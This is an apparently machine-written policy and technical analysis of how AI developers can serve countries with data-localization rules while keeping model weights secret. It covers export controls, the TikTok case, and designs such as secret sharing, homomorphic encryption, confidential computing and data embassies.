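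Customers in the Emirates get older or smaller models. At the end of August they could use only GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By late November OpenAI had added GPT-5.5, from April, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna, while American customers had the GPT-6 series. OpenAI may be holding back its best weights out of caution, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. In South Korea, chips seem to be the obstacle. Yoo (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes South Korean 'inference residency' amid rapid ChatGPT growth* that the company was trying to secure enough computing power there to offer inference. By late November South Korea was still a storage-only region.

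### Whole weights in someone else's building

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so a data centre spreads it over many. Each chip holds some of the actual weights rather than a secret share of them, and all the chips are close together, usually in one building. Disk encryption protects the files when the machines are off, and access rules keep most employees away from them. But the weights have to be readable inside the chips for the model to run at full speed. The reconstruction threshold is therefore one, and one order to one operator can be enough to obtain all the weights.

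A developer may even put its weights in a building the customer owns. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on machines that customers install on their own premises and can disconnect from the internet. Google named Singaporean government agencies among the early customers. Those agencies have Gemini's full weights on machines in rooms they control. Google relies on confidential computing in both the CPUs and the Nvidia GPUs to keep customers from reading the weights. Nobody has publicly reported that a customer extracted them, but this is weak evidence, since a customer that had would keep it secret.

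Other cloud services have a local company run the servers. 21Vianet, a Chinese company, has long operated Microsoft's cloud in mainland China. In France, Orange and Capgemini set up a company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's cloud software for public bodies that want protection from American law. If a model with secret weights ran on such a cloud, the local company's staff would administer the servers, much as GCBD's staff took physical control of Apple's servers in Guizhou.

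### Markets that developers serve from outside or not at all

OpenAI and Anthropic leave China and Russia off their lists of supported countries. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software in China that was still using its service. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported countries, wherever they operate, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker can't use Claude, even on servers in Frankfurt.

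When OpenAI cut off China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, on servers outside China. The Ningbo furniture maker could have bought such a service without the weights entering China. With information about fewer than 100,000 people in its prompts and nothing sensitive, it would not have needed to go through a data-export procedure.

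A developer that stays out of a country loses the revenue it would have earned there but fully protects its weights from that country's localization laws. An American developer can expect little revenue in China, which requires public chatbots to be on file with a regulator, or in Russia, which may soon reserve whole fields for Russian models, so it gives up less by staying out of those countries than it would by leaving India.

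### TikTok's recommendation model

The United States has itself required a foreign company to put a model under domestic control. TikTok uses a model developed by its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to choose which videos each user sees. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. A sale would count only if the American business stopped cooperating with ByteDance on operating the recommendation algorithm.

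TikTok had been sending its American traffic to servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company, since 2022. But U.S. lawmakers still worried that the Chinese government could give orders to ByteDance, whose engineers maintained the model. So the law went beyond a rule on where data is processed and addressed who controls the model.

ByteDance also needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm that another government was demanding, because in 2020 China had put personalised recommendation technology on its list of restricted exports.

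Under a compromise that took effect in January 2026, a new American joint venture runs TikTok's data security and recommendations in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle hosts it in its American cloud. Press reports describe the algorithm as licensed from ByteDance, which led critics to ask whether the cooperation that American law forbids has ended.

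ByteDance kept its original model but lost control of a copy. For a company mainly worried about secrecy, losing control of the copy matters more than keeping the original, because the American operator, and through it the American government, can now access the retrained weights. Another country that wanted similar control over an American chatbot could cite this case.

### The American control on weights that never took effect

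In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, if their developers kept those weights secret. A related provision extended the requirement to certain weights produced abroad with American technology.

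Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department formally withdrew it eighteen months later, in November 2026, along with issuing a new rule on chips that removed the category for model weights, 4E091, from the control list.

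The loss of that category weakens an American company's legal position when a host government orders it to surrender weights. An export control on weights could have given a cloud company in M a legal ground to refuse, like the one Apple once had in China, because handing a secret model to M's government would have been an unlicensed export. The company could still cite other American rules, such as those against dealing with blacklisted organisations, but it no longer has one written for weights.

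The control would also have made it harder to spread shares across countries. A developer sending shares to Canada, Germany and Japan would have had to ask whether the control covered a share of the weights. The answer might have differed from the one for prompts, and the rule ended before anyone had to settle the question.

### Computing power for Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. The new rule deals with Chinese companies that rent the use of such chips in other countries.

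A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much a chip can calculate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

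The rule also reaches developers that sell only their models' answers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites a passage in the preamble covering a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but provides models to a Chinese company. Suppose an American developer rents chips in Germany and uses them to serve the Ningbo furniture maker. Handling the furniture maker's emails takes far fewer than 750 chips. But the data centre's operator has to count every customer with a Chinese parent, including the customers of developers who rent from it, so it will ask the developer who its customers are.

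Splitting the weights could make the limit easier to reach. Under the rule, separate sites count together if their operators link them to work as one pooled resource. Suppose the servers in Canada, Germany and Japan each use the equivalent of 300 H100 chips to answer Chinese companies' prompts. Each is below the threshold, but together they use 900. Since no server can answer a prompt without the others, a regulator could easily regard them as linked. Answering a prompt with split weights also takes more computing, so a developer that splits its weights would reach the limit with fewer customers than one that doesn't.

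The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if certain reports are filed. If a developer wanted an American, a Japanese and an Indonesian company to run its three servers in Jakarta, only the American one could get chips without a licence. The easiest course would be to use American operators for all three, but then an American order could reach every share. That matters little to an American developer, whose government can already reach the original weights, but much more to a French or Korean one. The Emirates also face a licence requirement, except for transactions that involve only approved companies, so Washington has some control over how fast in-country inference can grow there.

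The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, including those of social media companies, because the bureau thinks they pose less of a threat. The American government thus let Chinese companies rent chips abroad for the same kind of model that, in TikTok's case, it had insisted on controlling at home.

The rule may not survive in this form. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly given it the power to regulate remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by 22 November. A court could conclude that the bureau supported the bill because it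 lacked that power. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

### A threatened tax on building abroad

On 20 November, four days after the chip rule, President Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres in other countries would face a "tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he first said the government wouldn't allow such projects, then said companies could build them but would pay for it. He said his administration would stop a planned data centre in Finland. His reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them".

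Trump had no formal measure behind his threat to tax U.S. companies that build data centers overseas. He gave no rate, date or list of companies, and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. They want tighter rules for the industry, but they might not pass this tax.

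Six days later, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) still described it as a threat. The law Trump signed on 3 December instead encourages building at home by speeding up federal approval of energy projects. The White House expects this to allow more data centres in the US, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026). But by 20 November, American voters had favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballots, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

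The threat also contradicts the administration's other policies. Mondaq (2026) describes both the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of the full range of American AI technology abroad, and the 2025 agreements to send advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are working with the local company G42 on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster. A tax on overseas data centres would fall on projects that Washington has been promoting.

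### Trade agreements against localization

A third way for the US government to keep weights from going abroad is to persuade other countries to drop the rules that draw them there. The recent trade deals and El Salvador's change of law are part of this effort. The texts of the older agreements show how much such agreements can achieve.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bans local-server requirements, but its digital chapter doesn't apply to government purchasing or to information that companies process for a government. Shared Services Canada's plan to keep federal data in Canada concerns that kind of information, so the ban probably can't stop it. For finance, the agreement forbids local-server requirements as long as the regulator has immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to data held abroad. India's central bank gave access as its reason for requiring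 payment data to be stored in India, so a similar clause might in principle meet its concern, but India hasn't agreed to one with the United States.

China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, alongside Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Southeast Asia. The agreement bans members from requiring companies to use local servers. But a member may depart from the ban for a legitimate public policy aim, and it decides for itself whether the measure is necessary. Other members can't dispute measures it takes to protect its essential security. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the agreement to avoid putting a server in China.

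### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose country M requires prompts to be processed within its borders, and the United States enacts Trump's tax. An American developer must then either build in M and pay the tax or stay at home and lose M's customers. Splitting the weights doesn't help, because M wants all three servers on its soil and the United States wants none of them abroad.

If M had only a storage rule, the two demands would be compatible. The developer could keep a database of prompts in M and run the model entirely on servers in the United States. The weights would then be out of reach of M's government, and the developer would not need to split them.

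A tax on *building* would leave the developer a third option, which is to rent machines in M from a company that isn't American. Gulf companies see an opportunity in this, and The National quotes one Saudi supplier of cooling systems as delighted by the prospect of less American competition. But the weights would then be in a building, and perhaps on servers, owned by a company from M or a neighbouring country, and no American firm would be in a position to refuse M's orders. The tax is meant to keep technology away from rivals, but it could leave American weights less protected than they are in Amazon's data centre in Mumbai.

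With China the conflict already exists, because chips need an American licence. A developer that agreed to put all three servers in Shanghai would have to persuade the US government to allow the hardware there. It might succeed, since the administration approved sales of certain advanced chips to mainland China in December 2025. If the government refused, the developer could use Chinese chips, but it would then have to trust their makers as well as the operators, and any confidential computing meant to keep China out would depend on Chinese hardware.

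The order in which the two demands arrive also matters. If the United States tells a developer to keep its weights at home before it has entered M, the developer loses a market. If it has already put a copy in M, it can shut down the service and have the operators delete their files, but it can't check that M's government didn't copy them first.

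## Can a market be served without putting every share inside it?

It can, but every method has a serious drawback. Cryptography can keep the weights out of M, but today it is far too slow for a chatbot, and M's regulator would have to accept that an unreadable version of a prompt doesn't legally count as the prompt. Confidential computing is fast and complies with the strictest rule, but it puts the weights in M and makes the developer rely on the chips to protect them. A data embassy needs a treaty that M has little reason to sign. Otherwise, the developer can offer M a less capable model or not serve it at all.

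### One server stays abroad

With the two-server method, the developer could put one server in M and the other in Canada, so M's government could seize only one of the two weight shares it needs. A share of every prompt would go to Canada, and the two servers would exchange masked numbers throughout the calculation. Under a processing rule, this works only if M doesn't count a share of a prompt as the data. If it does, the Canadian server has to move to M.

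The method is slow even when the servers are side by side. Ma and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on two servers with one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU each. Processing 64 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) took 10.6 seconds. It also used up 160 gigabytes of one-time keys, which a helper has to make and deliver in advance. These tests treated the weights as public, so hiding them as well would take longer.

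Distance makes the delay much worse. BERT-base, an older language model with roughly a hundred million weights, took 1.15 seconds on the same two servers. Ma and colleagues projected 9.9 seconds for servers with a 4-millisecond round trip between them. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of messages. *Beyond Latency* (2026), a comparison of cryptographic methods, uses a 70-millisecond round trip for its long-distance tests, which is more realistic for servers on two continents. At that delay, the servers would spend about 78 seconds waiting for messages.

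A chatbot also needs a new pass through the model for every token it writes. If each pass took as many rounds, a 100-token answer from a model as small as BERT-base would take more than two hours. Processing many users' prompts together produces more answers in the same time, but each user still waits just as long.

Zhang and colleagues hide the weights as well as the prompt. They cite an earlier system of this kind that took over 60 seconds to run BERT-base, which takes less than a second without protection. Their own system keeps several models of different sizes and picks the smallest one that can handle each prompt, without revealing the choice to the servers. This makes it up to 1.95 times as fast, but its largest models are still about the size of BERT.

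Putting both servers in one building would avoid the delay, but *Beyond Latency* points out that collusion is then harder to rule out.

### The weights stay abroad and the prompt leaves masked

The developer can also keep all the weights abroad and have a machine on the user's side do part of the work. A running model alternates between multiplying by its weights and steps that need no weights, such as rescaling the results. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider's GPUs do the multiplications and a machine the user controls does the other steps. The user's machine adds a random mask to its numbers before each multiplication and removes the mask's effect from the result afterwards.

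For example, if the provider holds the weights 37 and 21 and the prompt values are 5 and 8, the user's machine needs 5×37 + 8×21 = 353.

1. During setup, both sides agree on the public numbers 3 and 7, and the provider reveals that 3×37 + 7×21 = 258.
2. For this prompt, the user's machine secretly picks 4. It adds 4×3 and 4×7 to its values and sends 17 and 36.
3. The provider returns 17×37 + 36×21 = 1,385.
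4. The user's machine subtracts 4×258 = 1,032 and gets 353.

The two weights can't be worked out from the number 258 alone, and Huang and colleagues prove this for the general case. But the user's machine also has the result for 5 and 8, which is 353. That gives it two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is 37 and 21. In a real model, each multiplication involves thousands of weights and each token adds an equation, so in principle a few thousand tokens of text would be enough to work out the weights.

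To prevent this, Huang and colleagues use a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts, and let it run only approved software that can't solve such equations. If that machine is in M, the weights are only as safe as its hardware, even though the developer never stored any weights in the country.

The provider also learns something about the prompt. It knows the public numbers 3 and 7, so it can cancel the mask by calculating 7×17 − 3×36 = 11, which is seven times the first prompt value minus three times the second. Using more public numbers during setup would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights to the user's machine. In the tests, attackers could recover over 97.5% of tokens without masking and about 1.3% with it. However, the tests used three existing attacks, which weren't designed to cancel this kind of mask.

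Huang and colleagues ran everything on one cloud machine with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. If the user's machine were in M and the GPUs were abroad, each of the 32 layers in a model like Llama-3-8B would need about four exchanges, one after another. At 70 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take about nine seconds, and a 100-token answer would take about 15 minutes.

Traffic is also a problem. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which a weak computer sends its matrix calculations to a data centre. The server sends back about 13.8 megabytes for every token, or nearly 7 gigabytes for a 500-token answer. A user's computer with a GPU can halve the traffic by evaluating 71 of the 256 matrices itself, but it needs the weights in those matrices, which would put over a quarter of the matrices in M.

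This design keeps the weights out of M, but masked prompts still leave the country. Under a processing rule, the design complies only if M's regulator accepts that a masked prompt doesn't count as the data.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

With homomorphic encryption, a server abroad can apply its unencrypted weights to a prompt that only the user can decrypt. This requires neither a second operator nor splitting the weights. An American developer could keep the weights in the United States and serve M from there, and only ciphertext would leave M.

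The encryption allows additions and multiplications but few other operations. The software has to approximate steps such as comparing two numbers, using long series of additions and multiplications. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further multiplications, so the server regularly has to run a compute-intensive refresh step called bootstrapping.

Speeds have improved quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* reported in September 2026 that processing a 128-token prompt took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100. In November 2026, You, Yang and colleagues reported in *TurboFHE* that a prompt of that length took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. They also cut the time for BERT-base on one A100 GPU from the roughly ten minutes reported for an earlier system to 25 seconds.

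These times cover only reading the prompt. Even on eight H100s, a user would wait 25 seconds for the first word, and the server would have to do more encrypted work for each token after it. The most capable models are also much larger than Llama-3-8B.

*ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to the encryption by using a type of model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the server can add and subtract encrypted numbers instead of multiplying them. This made one of the main matrix steps six to eight times as fast on an ordinary processor, though the tests covered only parts of a model. A developer would have to train a model of this type specially, because converting its best existing model would change the weights.

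Homomorphic encryption protects the weights from M better than any other design that serves M with the same model, because no machine in M computes with them. The open-source Llama system has one small exception. The user's device looks up the numbers that stand for each word, so the table of those numbers, which is part of the model, has to be in M.

The developer also can't see what people ask, which makes abuse harder to detect. Ma and colleagues raise this problem for private inference in general and suggest limiting how often people can use a service and checking answers where they become readable. For a chatbot, that check would happen on the user's device in M.

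The legal weakness is the same as for shares. A regulator who treats encrypted data as data, as the American bulk-data rule does, would conclude that the foreign server is processing M's prompts.

### Some layers at home and the rest abroad

Dividing the model by layers is the simplest design and the fastest of those that send something abroad. A server in M runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate values to a server in Canada, which runs the rest. Each token needs only one exchange across the border, so a 100-token answer takes about seven seconds longer at 70 milliseconds per exchange. Neither side uses cryptography beyond an ordinary secure connection.

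The intermediate values are not secret shares, however, and they reveal the prompt. After one layer, the model still represents each token by its own list of numbers, and the list for "diabetes" differs in recognisable ways from the list for "holiday". Huang and colleagues trained attack models on 80% of the texts in four collections and used the remaining 20% as private prompts. The attack models recovered over 97% of the tokens from the output of the first attention layer. They could still recover about 85% when an existing defence added random noise to the prompt.

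The prompt is harder to recover when the cut comes after more layers, but M's government can take the weights of every extra layer in M. Cutting a 32-layer model after layer 8 would put a quarter of its layers in M. Moving the cut also doesn't protect the answer, because the last layers reveal it as clearly as the first layers reveal the prompt. To hide both, the developer would have to run the first and last layers in M and only the middle ones abroad.

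Another variant processes the prompt on the user's side and has the provider generate the answer. Huang and colleagues found that this protected the prompt but let attackers recover about 97% of the answer. It also required a copy of the model on the user's side.

A developer would struggle to argue that values like these aren't the user's data, so the design fails under a processing rule. A storage rule would allow the design, but the developer wouldn't need it because the whole model could stay abroad.

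### The whole model in sealed hardware

With confidential computing, the developer puts the complete weights in M and relies on the hardware to hide them. The developer sends in an encrypted file of the weights, then the key to decrypt it, and no prompt leaves the country.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for this. Each weight matrix is encrypted with its own random key, and a master key encrypts those keys. To load the model, a machine must request the master key from a key service, which the developer could keep abroad. The service releases the key only if the machine meets the conditions written in the file, such as what software it must run.

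This lets the developer refuse keys to new machines, but it doesn't protect a model that is already running. Zhu and colleagues consider only an attacker who has the file but not the key. Once the key is in a machine in M, the secrecy of the weights depends on that machine's hardware, and the developer can't take the key back. M could also require the key service to be inside its borders, as happened with Apple's iCloud keys in China.

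The speed is acceptable. *SecureInfer* (2025) combines a protected area of an Intel processor with an ordinary GPU. It takes about twice as long as the GPU alone and produces 8.44 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes about 12 seconds. It reaches that speed partly by keeping only the most sensitive parts of the model in the protected area and the rest on the GPU. Belikov and Fedotov report a 20–30% overhead for the added computation with Llama-2 7B, but their method hides only prompts, and the unprotected chip has the weights. A developer worried about M's government would have to put the whole model on GPUs with built-in protection.

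The published guarantees usually don't cover the attacks that a government is best placed to make. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, supply-chain tampering and side channels (clues such as timing or power use), and call these exclusions standard practice. Belikov and Fedotov exclude similar attacks and add that some confidential GPUs don't encrypt their main memory.

In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that exploits these exclusions. They placed a device costing less than a thousand dollars between a server's processor and its memory. With it they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines that were supposed to be secure even against their own operators, and a government could do the same.

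He and colleagues note that such systems also depend on the hardware vendor. A government that could compel the chipmaker might not need to attack the chip.

Even so, this is the only design that runs a developer's best model at a useful speed under a processing rule. It also allows a company from M to run the servers, since it is built for an operator who can't be trusted.

### Servers under another state's law

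A *data embassy* is a set of servers that one state keeps on another state's territory, with some of the legal protection of a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement with Estonia in 2017 and another with Monaco in 2021. Under the Estonian agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not search or seize what is inside the premises, or enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia keeps copies of government databases there so that the state can keep working if its servers at home fail or an invader takes them.

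Both agreements protect a government's own systems, but a similar treaty could in principle cover a private company's AI model. If the developer's home state had a data embassy in M, the servers would be on M's territory, but M's government would have no legal power to seize the weights. The developer's own government would have that power, but it can already reach the original weights.

An embassy that M opened in Canada would not help the developer. M's law would apply there, so M could order the operators to hand over their shares.

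If M localizes data to help its police or its building industry, it might accept a foreign embassy on its soil, as long as the app saved a readable copy of each prompt in an ordinary database in M. If M localizes data because it fears foreign governments, it would probably refuse, because the embassy would put its citizens' prompts under foreign law.

Some governments have proposed hosting data embassies for others. India's finance minister announced in 2023 that India would help other countries set them up in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would apply foreign law in certain data centres there. Both proposals are meant to attract other countries' data, and neither would exempt a service for the host country's residents from the host country's data laws.

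The protection is also only legal. M would still control the electricity, the network cables and the land around the building. If its agents broke in, the developer's government could protest, but M would already have the weights. A developer could reduce this risk by using confidential computing inside the embassy.

### A lesser model, or none

The developer can also limit what M's government could gain by putting a small or older model in M and keeping its best one elsewhere, as OpenAI seems to do in the Emirates, whatever its reasons. The government could still get all the weights of the smaller model, but losing them would do less damage. Customers with hard problems get worse answers, though, and the developer can lose those customers to a competitor willing to bring a better model into M.

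Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its weights don't need to be kept secret. A hospital in M could run one on its own machines without a foreign developer. Zhu and colleagues note that organisations often train such models further on medical, legal or financial data and then keep the new weights secret, because those weights may reveal the data. If the hospital did this, the weights needing protection would be its own, and it has less reason than a foreign developer to fear M's government.

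The original developer gives up more by publishing its weights than by putting them in M, because any government can then get the model, and so can anyone who wants to remove its safeguards. Publishing makes sense for a model the developer meant to publish anyway, but not as a way to protect its best one.

If the developer stays out of M, M's government can't take the weights under its own laws. Suppose the developer estimates that losing its weights would cost it 20 billion dollars, and that entering M carries a 5% chance of the government taking them. The expected loss is a billion dollars, so the developer should enter only if it expects to earn more than that there. If confidential computing cut the chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to 200 million dollars, and many more markets would be worth entering. This calculation leaves out the harm to other people if a government misused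 the model.

M can still get a capable model if the developer stays out. Users there may reach the service through a VPN, and M's companies can turn to open models or to another developer that accepts the risk.

### The designs under three kinds of rule

In the table, "works" means the developer can lawfully serve M while keeping the weights secret. The last column applies if every company that runs part of the service must be from M. Transfer restrictions may add conditions to any design that sends something abroad.

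| Design | Storage rule | Processing rule | Processing rule with a domestic operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two servers abroad | Works, but very slow | Works only if a share isn't the data | Fails, because M can compel both operators |
| Masked prompts, weights abroad | Works while the user's machine stays secure | Works only if a masked prompt isn't the data and the user's machine stays secure | Fails, because M can compel the company that holds the weights |
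| Encrypted prompts, weights abroad | Works, but very slow | Works only if ciphertext isn't the data | Fails, because M can compel the company that holds the weights |
| First layers in M, the rest abroad | Lawful, but M can take some of the weights | Fails, because the values sent abroad reveal the prompt | Fails for the same reason |
| Whole model in confidential hardware in M | Not needed | Works if the hardware withstands M's government | Works if the hardware also withstands the operator |
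| Data embassy in M | Not needed | Works if M signs a treaty and keeps to it | Works only if the treaty also lifts the operator rule |
| Smaller or open model in M | Not needed | Lawful, but M can take that model | Lawful, but M can take that model |
| Staying out | Weights safe, no revenue | Weights safe, no revenue | Weights safe, no revenue |
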